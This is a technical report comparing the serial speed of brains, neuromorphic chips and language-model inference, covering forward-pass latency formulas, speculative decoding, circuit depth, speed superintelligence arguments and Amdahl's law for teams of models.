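Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) used general-purpose software to obtain the result for the two servers, in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*. The cores lost time fetching data from main memory. The data was missing from the cache in 43% of lookups with one way of assigning the work to 64 cores, and in 25% with another.

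*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports the current record, a simulation that runs 22.7 times faster than real time. It uses four chips with 5,888 cores in total, so each core simulates about 13 neurons. Each core has its own small memory, which it can reach in six clock cycles. At the record speed, each 0.1 ms step of simulated time takes 4.4 µs, or more than 8,000 cycles.

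Updating 13 simple neurons takes only a small part of that time. Most of it goes to collecting the spikes, sending them to other cores and looking up the synapses they affect. Each core runs six threads, or streams of instructions, and an average thread handles fewer than three synapses per step. But the busiest thread handles several times as many, and the next step can't start until it has finished.

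Adding hardware doesn't necessarily speed up a simulation. With eight chips instead of four, the simulation slowed to at most 15.6 times real time. Neuroscientists want to reach 100 times real time so they can study learning that takes days. At that speed each step could last only 1 µs, and a single message between computers takes at least half of that. On graphics processors, one widely used program starts four routines per step at 2.5 µs each, which limits it to about ten times real time.

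Four Graphcore chips used about 290 watts to simulate one square millimeter of cortex. The model is simpler than real cortex, because its neurons have no dendrites and its synapses don't learn. Simulations of larger areas run more slowly, and a model of 32 macaque visual areas still runs much slower than real time.

### Giving every neuron its own circuit

BrainScaleS, a family of chips from Heidelberg University, represents each neuron with an analog circuit that has a real capacitor and a real leak, so its voltage follows the equation for a leaky neuron without any arithmetic. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) explains that these circuits use large currents and small capacitors, which makes them 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than living neurons. Small transistors are fast for the same reason.

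Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues ran a version of the cortical model on BrainScaleS-1 at 10,000 times real time (*Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, 2024). A year of activity took 53 minutes, compared with 16 days at the Graphcore chips' speed. But the researchers had to cut the model to 7,712 neurons with about 310 inputs each, a twelfth of the usual number. Changing the settings and simulating ten seconds of activity took about ten seconds in total, so experiments this short ran no faster than real time.

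The newer BrainScaleS-2 runs about 1,000 times faster than biology and has 512 neurons on each chip. An analog circuit can't switch between neurons, so a network can have only as many neurons as there are physical circuits (Heinemann and Schemmel, 2026, *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System*). Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the full cortical model would need more than 2,000 of these chips.

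A digital core can simulate many neurons, but it has to update them one at a time. Suppose a 3 GHz core needs 100 cycles to update one neuron and handle its spikes. In real time, it has 300,000 cycles for each 0.1 ms step, enough for 3,000 neurons. At 1,000 times real time, it has only 300 cycles per step, enough for three. On BrainScaleS, all the neurons change at once, so adding more doesn't slow the network down as long as the connections between them can carry the spikes fast enough.

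Those connections become the bottleneck when a network needs more than one chip. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025), in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, measured a delay of 0.9 to 1.3 µs for a spike sent from one chip to another. At 1,000 times real time, this is about 1 ms in the model, close to the 1.1 ms that Oláh and colleagues measured between neighboring cortical cells. At 10,000 times real time, the same delay would be 9 to 13 ms, as long as a whole neural step. Heinemann and Schemmel have designed a direct link between chips with a simulated delay as low as 16 ns. Analog neurons can't pause for a late spike as a digital simulation can, so if spikes take too long to arrive, the operators have to slow down the whole network.

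## How many serial steps a language model takes per second

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It chooses each token by running the text so far through a neural network, a step called a forward pass. A large model in ordinary service writes about 50 tokens a second, so each token takes about 20 ms, or about 28 million clock cycles on a chip running at 1.41 GHz.

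### Why layers and tokens have to wait

Most language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a feedforward network transforms the result. Each layer's output is the next layer's input, so the layers must run one after another. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers and 70 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

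After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. The next pass needs that token as input, so an 80-layer model writing a 500-token reply has to compute 40,000 layers one after another. Reading a user's question takes fewer serial steps, because all its tokens are available from the start and the chips can process them in parallel within each layer. The chips keep the intermediate results, so later passes only process the newest token.

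Chips can also run passes for many users at once, which raises total output without shortening the series of passes behind each reply. In November 2026 the benchmarking group MLCommons published results for a rack of NVIDIA processors. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the rack generated 48,929 tokens a second while serving 1,536 requests at once, but each user got 31.9. With five requests, each user got 160.9 tokens a second, about five times as many, but the rack's total fell by a factor of 61, to 804.

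### The time for one token

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, worked out how long a token has to take. Ege Erdil, a researcher at the institute Epoch, starts with a single chip, which has two jobs in each pass. It has to read every weight from memory, and it has to do a multiplication and an addition with each one. It can do both jobs at the same time, so the slower one sets the pace:

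time per token = max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes each one takes up, B the number of bytes the chip can read per second, b the number of requests it handles together and C the number of operations it can do per second. NVIDIA's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) for AI, reads 3.3 trillion bytes and does about 10¹⁵ operations a second. For Llama 3 70B at two bytes per weight, reading takes 42 ms and the arithmetic for one request takes 0.14 ms. The chip could handle about 300 requests together before the arithmetic took longer than the reading. (An H100 has room for only 80 billion bytes and this model needs 140 billion, so the example is hypothetical.)

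Several chips can share the work. Each holds a block of every weight matrix, so both terms shrink in proportion to the number of chips. But each number that comes out of a matrix multiplication is a sum, and its parts now sit on different chips. The chips have to exchange and add these partial sums before the next multiplication can start, which engineers call a reduction. Erdil counts four reductions in each layer, two in attention and two in the feedforward network. With n chips, L layers, r reductions per layer and a time t_r for each reduction,

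time per token = L × r × t_r + max(pN/B, 2Nb/C)/n

However, t_r grows with n. If the chips hold the matrix as a grid of blocks, each reduction involves about √n chips. If those chips pass messages around a ring, the partial sums travel around it once to be added up, and the totals travel around again to reach every chip. This takes 2(√n − 1) hops of about 1 µs each. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with four reductions per layer, so communication takes about 0.64 ms × (√n − 1) per pass through the model.

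| Chips | Communication | Reading weights | Time per token | Tokens per second (about) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 ms | 10.6 ms | 11.2 ms | 90 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 6.5 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 4.3 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 6.2 ms | 160 |
| 400 | 12.2 ms | 0.1 ms | 12.3 ms | 80 |

Beyond 26 chips, each extra one adds more communication time than it saves in reading. With h for the time per hop, the best number is

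n = (pN/(B × L × r × h))^(2/3)

which for this model is (42.4 ms/0.32 ms)^(2/3), or 26. Four hundred chips are slower than four, even for a customer who doesn't care about the cost.

Communication also matters more than memory at the best size. Halving the time per hop would shorten the time per token by 35%, while doubling the memory speed would shorten it by 24%. Erdil estimates that the time per token grows roughly as the square root of the number of weights. Google's measurements on its PaLM models fit this well: 4 ms for 8 billion weights, 13 ms for 62 billion and 32 ms for 540 billion.

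Real chips don't easily reach these speeds. Starting a reduction on an H100 takes about 7 µs before any hop, so 320 reductions add more than 2 ms per token. Other ways of connecting the chips, such as a tree, need fewer hops than a ring when there are many chips. The fastest commercial service for Llama 3 70B on NVIDIA chips in 2024 generated about 150 tokens per second, within a factor of two of the ideal figure.

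### Forecasts of 0.7 ms and 20 ms

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt calculated that a forward pass could take about 0.7 ms. He treated the pass as a chain of 160 matrix multiplications, the number in DeepMind's 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla, and split each across hundreds of NVIDIA A100 chips. He estimated that each multiplication would take 4 to 5 µs, after allowing for network delay and for chips that are idle more than half the time. He compared the result with the roughly 250 ms a person takes to read a word.

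*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, January 2024) estimates a much longer time. On an A100, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 µs, or more than 6,000 clock cycles, because fetching data and starting the routine take so long. A multiplication large enough to use the chip well takes about 100 µs. If each token needs 200 of these in a row, it takes 20 ms, which allows 50 tokens a second.

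The two forecasts assume chains of nearly the same length. Two hundred multiplications at the 4.5 µs minimum would take 0.9 ms, close to Steinhardt's figure. The forecasts differ because Steinhardt thought that chips could stay reasonably busy during such short multiplications, while Erdil's measurements suggested that they couldn't. The 20 ms forecast was therefore for a pass that uses the hardware efficiently, and a provider willing to waste most of each chip's capacity could go faster. Erdil's 2025 formula puts the limit for a 70-billion-weight model on H100s at 4.3 ms, between the two forecasts.

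Erdil also argued in 2024 that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of that time thought faster than people. He estimated that the brain could perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that a forward pass needed 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations. By these figures, the brain has enough computing power to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second.

But this calculation covers only half of the bound on running time, the total work divided by the throughput (W/R). The other half is the serial depth multiplied by the time per step. If a stage of neurons could do one matrix multiplication in a 10 ms neural step, a brain running this model would need two seconds for the chain of 200 behind each token. That is a hundred times slower than the chips, however many neurons the brain had. Brains do well with slow parts because they don't use chains this long for quick responses. Erdil's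 argument shows that the chips of 2024 had no great advantage in total computing, but it does not affect their advantage in serial speed.

In the discussion under the post, Erdil accepted that models write faster than people. He took 50 tokens a second to be about 20 words, while a person typing quickly writes perhaps one word a second. He argued that this twentyfold advantage is tiny compared with computers' advantage in multiplying 32-bit numbers, which he put at ten billion or more, so no single ratio describes how much faster computers are.

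### The speeds of 2026

Ordinary service in 2026 was still close to Erdil's 50 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. This implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. The fast version runs on Cerebras chips, which are the size of a whole silicon wafer and keep the model's weights in on-chip memory.

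A few weeks later OpenAI offered a fast version of a newer model on NVIDIA's general-purpose Blackwell GPUs. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that it runs at up to eight times the standard speed.

| System | Model | Tokens per second for one user | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54 | 19 ms |
| OpenAI, on Cerebras chips | GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 750 | 1.3 ms |
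| Eight NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs | Llama 4, 400 billion weights | over 1,000 | 1 ms |
| NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 3,431 | 0.29 ms |
| Taalas HC1 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | about 17,000 | 0.06 ms |

The Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 chips, reduces both parts of Erdil's formula. The chips hold the weights in 128 GB of fast on-chip memory, so reading them takes little time. To cut the communication time, software schedules the exact clock cycle of every transfer between chips before the run begins. According to NVIDIA, chips normally have to choose a link, check that the other chip is ready and settle conflicts for each transfer, and for the tiny messages of a fast reply this can take longer than sending the data. The LPX also starts sending results in 320-byte pieces while the multiplication is still running. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens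 a second with 100,000 tokens of input and 3,382 with 10,000.

In August 2026 NVIDIA called this speed a record, but a much smaller model had already gone faster. The startup Taalas makes the HC1, a chip with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits, and reports a speed of over 17,000 tokens a second for one user. The chip doesn't have to fetch weights from outside memory, and a single chip doesn't have to exchange messages with others, so both terms of the formula are close to zero.

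Some of this speed comes from an easy test. AnySilicon notes that Taalas used inputs and outputs of only 1,000 tokens, and stored the weights with very few bits each, which can make a model's answers worse. The chip also runs only one model. Switching to another means changing two layers of the design and manufacturing a new chip, which Taalas expects to take about two months. For a large model, Taalas has only simulated the speed. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens a second for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion weights and would need many chips.

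*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, a 2025 essay by the writer Gwern, lists ten ways to save time, including building the weights into a chip, merging several layers into one wide layer, running chips at higher clock speeds with stronger cooling, and designing programming languages that need fewer tokens. Gwern guesses that all ten together might reduce the time for one programming task from the 1.5 seconds a fast model took to about 10 ms. Some of them shorten each step and others reduce the number of serial steps, and he doesn't calculate how well they would combine.

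### Several tokens in one pass

Language model speed is usually measured in tokens per second, but this often overstates how many passes the model makes per second, mainly because of speculative decoding. In this method, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The chips can process the drafted tokens in parallel because, like the tokens of a user's question, they are all available before the pass starts.

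The large model accepts or rejects each drafted token by a rule that depends on how likely the two models find it. The software keeps the tokens before the first rejection and draws a replacement for the rejected one. Erdil explains that the rule leaves the large model's output statistically unchanged, so users get the same quality sooner. If the small model drafts g tokens and each has a chance a of being accepted, a round yields on average

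(1 − a^g)/(1 − a)

tokens. Erdil found acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9 for models in the Llama family. At 0.8, drafting five tokens yields about 3.4 per round.

Erdil's ideal figures for H100s are 4.3 ms per pass for Llama 3 70B and 1 ms for the 8-billion-weight version that drafts for it. At those speeds, a round of five draft passes and one check by the large model takes about 9.4 ms and yields 3.4 tokens, so the system writes about 356 tokens a second instead of 235. The large model makes only 106 passes a second, less than half as many as it would without drafting.

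Drafting doesn't remove the chain either. The small model still writes its five tokens one after another, each through 32 layers, and the large model's 80 layers follow. Each round is a chain of 240 layers for 3.4 tokens, or 71 layers per token, compared with 80 without drafting. Most of the gain comes from the small model's layers running faster.

Several of the speeds in the table rely on speculative decoding. NVIDIA used it for its Llama 4 result and says that, together with other software changes, it made the system four times as fast. If the model accepted three tokens per pass, 1,000 tokens a second would be only about 330 passes. The Groq system wrote code at 4,767 tokens a second, noticeably faster than it wrote ordinary text. It probably also produced several tokens per pass, because a plain forward pass takes the same time for any text, while predictable text such as code is easier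 to draft.

### Measuring serial depth

Counting layers is a rough way to measure how long a pass is, because engineers don't agree on what makes a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead uses circuit depth, which treats the whole network as a circuit of simple gates and counts the gates on the longest path from input to output. Each gate takes at most two numbers, so adding many numbers takes several gates in a row.

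Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero, which takes two steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies its four inputs by weights, adds the results in two rounds and replaces a negative sum with zero, which takes four steps. The output takes three more steps to multiply and add, which brings the depth to nine.

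Strictly, the depth of a network is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. The size condition is needed because an enormous table of answers could compute anything in a few steps. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that meets these conditions gives an upper limit. By this method, Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights has a depth of at most 4,490, and the version with 27 billion has a depth of at most 11,662. The larger model does far more work per pass, but its upper limit is only 2.6 times as high.

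Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, let each gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers and cap the circuit at 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer they give the approximation

depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token, S is the number of tokens in the text and the half-brackets mean rounding up. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, lists of 8,192 numbers and room for 8,192 tokens. Both logarithms are 13, so each layer has a depth of 52 + 13 + 17 = 82, and the whole pass has a depth of 6,560.

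Most of the 82 steps are additions. Three of the layer's four matrix multiplications each add up 8,192 products in 13 rounds. The fourth adds up about four times as many and needs 15 rounds. Attention takes seven rounds to compare tokens using lists of 128 numbers, and another 13 to add up what it collects from the earlier tokens. The remaining eight steps are multiplications and other small operations.

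Doubling the width of the network adds only four steps to each layer, and doubling the length of the text adds one. Depth therefore depends mainly on the number of layers and has grown slowly. Among open models that write out their reasoning, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000. They also found a flaw in the measure, which gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a recent model, a high depth because of a few long chains of tiny operations that account for very little of its computing.

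Both papers count steps only up to the next token, because they measure how much a model can work out without writing anything down. For serial speed, the chain continues from one token to the next, so a thousand tokens from Llama 3 70B make a chain of 6.6 million elementary steps. These steps aren't all equally well connected, because a transformer can pass information from its last layers back to its first only by writing a token. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each one carries at most 17 bits. Later passes can also look up stored results from earlier ones, but each layer can read only the results stored at that same layer.

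Depth is also an upper limit on the steps a pass could use, and a model may use far fewer for a given question. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend using depth alongside tests of what models can do without written reasoning. In 2026, Gould and colleagues used such tests to estimate how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete.

Depth can be used to separate the time a pass spends on arithmetic from the time it spends moving data. If each elementary step took 1.5 ns, the time of one addition, the 6,560 steps of Llama 3 70B would take about 10 µs. Erdil's formula gives 4.3 ms even with 26 H100s, more than 400 times as long. On the same basis, the 2,432 steps of Llama 3.1 8B for a 2,000-token text would take 3.6 µs. The HC1 removes much of the delay by building the weights into the chip, but it still takes about 59 µs, 16 times as long as the arithmetic.

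### Comparing a model with a brain

How much faster a model is than a brain depends on what one counts. The table compares the brain with Llama 3 70B at its best speed on H100s, 235 passes a second, and with Llama 3.1 8B on the HC1 at 17,000. It assumes one token per pass and three quarters of a word per token, a common rule of thumb for English. (Erdil's conversion, 20 words for 50 tokens, would roughly halve the models' word counts.)

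| Counted per second | Brain | Llama 3 70B | Ratio | Llama 3.1 8B on HC1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words written | 2 | 180 | 90 | 13,000 | 6,400 |
| Layers or neural steps in a row | 100 | 19,000 | 190 | 540,000 | 5,400 |
| Elementary operations in a row | 1,200 | 1.5 million | 1,300 | 41 million | 34,000 |

The figure of two words a second is for a fast typist. Reading is in some ways a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the fingers. At Steinhardt's 250 ms per word, people read about four words a second, which lowers the ratio for Llama 3 70B to 45.

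In the second row, the brain takes 100 neural steps a second, at 10 ms each. A typist who spends half a second on each word has time for 50 of these steps, while Llama 3 70B goes through about 107 layers per word. The model's lead over the typist is therefore about twice as large in serial steps as in words. Llama 3.1 8B goes through only 43 layers per word, so its lead is larger in words.

It's debatable whether one layer should count as one neural step. A stage of neurons adds up weighted inputs and applies a threshold, which is closer to one matrix multiplication than to a whole layer. Counting each of a layer's four matrix multiplications as a step raises the ratio for Llama 3 70B from 190 to about 750. But strongly coupled neurons complete a step in about 2 ms, which would lower the ratio from 190 to about 40. If the dendrites of a cortical neuron do the work of several layers, as some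 simulations suggest, the ratio is smaller again.

An engineer who works on AI chips made this kind of comparison in the discussion under Erdil's 2024 post. He assumed that neurons run at 1,000 steps a second and that about 187 ms of a 300 ms response are available for thinking, enough for 187 layers. He calculated that if a machine had a separate multiplier for every connection, ran at 10 GHz and took ten cycles per layer, it could go through those layers a million times faster. Erdil objected that a single chip of that kind for a brain-sized network would cover about two square kilometers, and that light would need several microseconds to cross it. The engineer replied that the layers could be spread over thousands of smaller chips with optical links.

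The HC1 is a small version of this idea. It takes about 1.8 µs per layer, whereas the engineer's design needs 1 ns. Using his figure of 1,000 neural steps a second, the HC1 is about 540 times as fast as the brain. The model it runs is tiny by 2026 standards.

In the third row, each neural step counts as 12 elementary operations: one to weight the inputs, ten rounds of pairwise addition to sum a thousand of them, and one to compare the total with the threshold. A transformer layer counted the same way takes 82, mostly because it contains four multiplications in a row and adds up more numbers in each. The ratio therefore rises about sevenfold from the second row to the third, although the hardware, model and brain are the same in both.

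All of these ratios are far below the roughly three million clock cycles that elapse during one spike. They are also based on one token per pass. If a system writes three tokens per pass, counting each token as a pass overstates the large model's layers and elementary operations per second by a factor of three, but the word count remains correct.

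## Whether faster hardware makes a faster thinker

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term speed superintelligence for a mind that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation (a computer model that reproduces a brain's inner workings) running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his illustrations. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

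Most of these calculations are right. At 10,000 times human speed, one second allows 2.8 hours of thought, and at a million times, an eight-hour day allows 913 years. Bostrom also imagines the fast mind watching a teacup fall for several hours, but a cup dropped from one meter lands in 0.45 s, which would feel like 75 minutes at 10,000 times human speed.

### The arithmetic behind 10,000

Bostrom's illustrations take the speedup as given. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* tries to derive one. It belongs to the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The supplement starts from transistors that switch a billion times a second and neurons that fire at most 100 times a second. It then allows 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, for each spike:

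10⁹ / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

In other words, the neuron takes 10 ms per spike and the machine takes 1 µs.

The figure for neurons is too low, since the fastest fire close to 1,000 times a second. Using that rate in the formula lowers the ratio to 1,000.

However, a chain of cells should be timed by the neural step rather than by firing rates or von Neumann's recovery times. The step is usually taken to be 10 ms, which happens to equal the gap between spikes at 100 Hz, so the original figure of 10,000 still holds, though for a different reason than the one given. It would be 2,000 with the 2 ms step of strongly coupled cells, and 30,000 with a 3 GHz clock and a 10 ms step.

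The allowance of 1,000 operations matters more. A billion operations a second is a typical clock rate, so each "operation" is best read as a clock cycle. A thousand cycles last 1 µs, long enough for about 100,000 gate delays of 10 ps each.

The small network that Spieler and colleagues fitted to a detailed model of a cortical cell gives a rough check on the 1,000-cycle allowance. It updates once per millisecond, or ten times in a 10 ms step. If each update takes about 25 additions and multiplications in a row, the whole step takes 250 of them, or about 0.4 µs at 1.5 ns each, which is less than half the allowance. A real neuron may need more, since the network imitates a simulated cell and doesn't learn, but 1,000 cycles looks like a reasonable guess for the serial depth of one neural step.

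### Dedicated circuits and shared chips

The calculation leaves out the total amount of work. The supplement imagines a machine with its own transistors for every neuron and hard-wired circuits that determine which neurons fire next. All the neurons then update at the same moment, so adding neurons doesn't slow the machine down. (The supplement concedes that such a machine couldn't learn, because its rules would be fixed in the wiring.)

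In hardware with a multiplier for every connection, most of the circuitry would go into the connections. In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, the chip engineer who proposed this design estimated that an H100 has about 560,000 multipliers. A network with 175 billion connections would then need 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. By the same count, a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would need the multipliers of about 180 million H100s. Because a spike is either present or absent, each synapse could use an adder instead, but the machine would still need 10¹⁴ of them. The engineer thought nobody would build such hardware for speed alone, since slower systems that share their circuits earn more from the same silicon.

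On shared chips, each circuit does the work of many neurons in turn, and the bound on running time from the start of the report applies. Suppose one second of human thought takes 10¹⁵ operations, the estimate in Erdil's post, and 100 neural steps in a row. If the machine does R operations a second and takes 1 µs for each step, it needs at least

T ≥ max(10¹⁵/R, 100 × 1 µs)

to do the same thinking. The table gives the result for different numbers of H100s, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second and drawing 700 watts.

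| H100s | Time for the work | Time for the steps | Greatest possible speedup | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 100 µs | 1 | 700 W |
| 100 | 10 ms | 100 µs | 100 | 70 kW |
| 10,000 | 100 µs | 100 µs | 10,000 | 7 MW |
| 1,000,000 | 1 µs | 100 µs | 10,000 | 700 MW |

A single chip can barely match a person's thinking speed, however quickly its transistors switch. Reaching the supplement's figure takes 10,000 fully used chips, and beyond that only a shorter step would increase the speed. If a neural step took 4.5 µs, the time an A100 needs for even the smallest matrix multiplication, the speedup could not exceed about 2,200.

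The estimate of 10¹⁵ operations is near the bottom of the range. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists estimates for the human brain from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending mostly on how much biological detail a model has to include. At 10¹⁸, the 10,000 chips would simulate a brain at only ten times the speed of a real one. At 10³⁰, they would need about 3,000 years to simulate one second.

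Zanichelli and colleagues also argue that memory capacity and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than arithmetic does. In *CerebroSim*, for example, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes (separate computers joined by a fast network) of a Chinese supercomputer. The simulation ran at 24 quadrillion operations a second, about 1% of those nodes' peak speed. Spikes arrive at scattered addresses in memory, and the messages that carry them average only 357 bytes, far too short to use the network well.

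A message takes 1.07 µs to get from one node to the next. At 10,000 times human speed, a whole neural step has to take less time than that. Feng and colleagues gain some time by using the brain's own delays. If a spike needs several milliseconds to reach a distant area, the software can send it while the neurons are still computing. But these delays shrink as the brain speeds up, and at 10,000 times human speed a 10 ms delay lasts only 1 µs.

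Energy is another obstacle. Schöfmann and colleagues' record simulation of a square millimeter of cortex used about 13 billionths of a joule each time a spike reached a synapse. By the estimate given earlier, this happens between 1.6 × 10¹³ and 4 × 10¹⁴ times a second in a whole brain. At the same energy per event, simulating a brain in real time would take between 0.2 and 5 megawatts, compared with the roughly 20 watts a brain uses. Running the simulation at 10,000 times real time would take between 2 and 50 gigawatts, roughly the output of 2 to 50 large nuclear reactors.

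### What physics permits

Yudkowsky and Soares have a reply to much of this. Their supplement presents its ratio as a claim about what is physically possible, with modern transistors setting a lower bound, rather than a prediction of how many operations it takes to simulate a neuron. Nothing in physics forbids giving every neuron its own circuit, so the cost of doing so with today's chips doesn't refute the claim.

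Small machines of this kind already exist. BrainScaleS, for example, has run a few thousand analog neurons at 10,000 times real time. Distance isn't a serious obstacle at this speed either, since light travels 300 m in the 1 µs allowed for a step. At a million times human speed, a step would last 10 ns and light would cover only 3 m, so parts that must exchange signals within one step would need to fit in a small room.

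The same passage makes the stronger claim that digital minds could be "overwhelmingly faster" using only computing hardware that existed in 2025. If "hardware" means transistors, this adds little to the claim about physics. If it means chips that companies can buy, the table above applies, and whether the claim holds depends on how many chips are available and how much work a thought takes. A reader could easily mistake evidence for one claim as evidence for the other.

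An emulation also needs an accurate model of a brain to run. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons of any animal at once. They distinguish an emulation, which has to work internally as the brain does, from a model that only produces similar output. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style. But if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, and faster hardware would speed up the answer without making it more accurate.

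### What extra thinking time adds

Faster hardware can produce better answers as well as earlier ones, because it allows more computation in the same time. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue played chess at about the level of the world champion, while programs on ordinary computers were considerably weaker. Erdil pointed out in the discussion under his post that those programs could have matched top players if they had been given orders of magnitude more time per move. The extra time would have let them look further ahead without any change to the programs themselves.

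Chess suits this treatment because everything a player needs to know is on the board. A mind that lacks information can't produce it by thinking for longer, just as the monkeys couldn't judge a cloud of dots from evidence that hadn't yet arrived. There may also be ideas that some minds can't reach however long they try. A chimpanzee, for example, would probably not arrive at calculus in ten thousand years of thought. Bostrom uses the term quality superintelligence for a mind that can do intellectual tasks people can't do in practice, and compares its advantage over people to people's advantage over other animals.

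This limit is less clear for people, who can write down results and build on them, and the studies of reaction time are no guide to speedups this large. A thousandfold speedup would let a person check more cases, read more and correct more mistakes. How much the final answer would improve depends on whether persistence helps with the problem or the problem needs an idea the person would never have.

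Designers can also trade speed and quality against each other. A language model with fewer layers answers sooner but less well. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* suggests running ten fast models side by side and keeping the best answer, which might equal one answer from a larger, slower model. Gwern adds that a fast but simple opponent can win a contest without thinking more deeply. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can beat a person at rock-paper-scissors every time by watching the person's fingers and changing its own move. A small lead is enough for much of this advantage, since a trader who is a billionth of a second faster may win most of the trades.

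### Many copies instead of one fast mind

If a company can't speed up a digital mind, it could run many copies. Bostrom calls a group of minds that together outperform any person a collective superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, notes for an online reading group on his book, compares faster minds with more minds using a search for a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Ten slow minds can't always do the work of one fast mind, which can do all their jobs in turn.

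One possible advantage of groups over a single fast mind is that their members know different things and approach problems differently. However, a single fast mind could try different approaches at different times, and copies of one mind would start out without that variety.

The history of science offers indirect evidence about the effect of adding more minds. A commenter on the notes counted significant advances using four published lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter attributed the decline to organization, since scientists have time to read only a tiny part of what others publish. A physicist who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, pointed instead to the growing difficulty of experiments. The first graphene experiments needed little more than a flake of the material and a few wires. A few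 years later, a publishable experiment could require stacking several flawless layers with wires in exact positions between them.

These explanations have different implications for a fast mind. If the difficulty is keeping up with everyone else's work, a mind that reads 10,000 times faster avoids it. If the remaining problems are harder, the fast mind faces them too, and some of the difficulty is in laboratory work.

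### Amdahl's law

The effect of speeding up part of a job, whether with more workers or faster ones, follows a formula that *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026) credits to a 1967 paper by the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Let the whole job take one unit of time. Suppose that a share p of it can go s times faster, and the remaining 1 − p can't go any faster. The job then takes

(1 − p) + p/s

and since it used to take 1, the speedup is

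S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks toward zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). Even with unlimited hardware, a job can run at most 20 times faster if 95% of it can be sped up, and at most twice as fast if only half can.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of up to five language models. Each team had to complete 20 programming subtasks. In one version, 18 of the subtasks were independent. In the second, ten formed a chain, and in the third, 16 depended on one another. The researchers treated these versions as jobs in which 90%, 50% and 20% of the work could be done in parallel. For five workers, the law allows speedups of at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times.

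As predicted, the most independent jobs gained the most from extra copies of a model, and the most serial ones gained almost nothing. Even with 90% of the work independent, the speedup averaged 2.2, significantly short of the law's limit, mainly because of two of the three models tested. That experiment assigned the subtasks in advance. When the teams had to divide the work themselves, they also ran into conflicts over shared files and spent time communicating. The law ignores this overhead, so it gives the best case for adding copies.

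### Fourteen times faster, 5.6 times sooner

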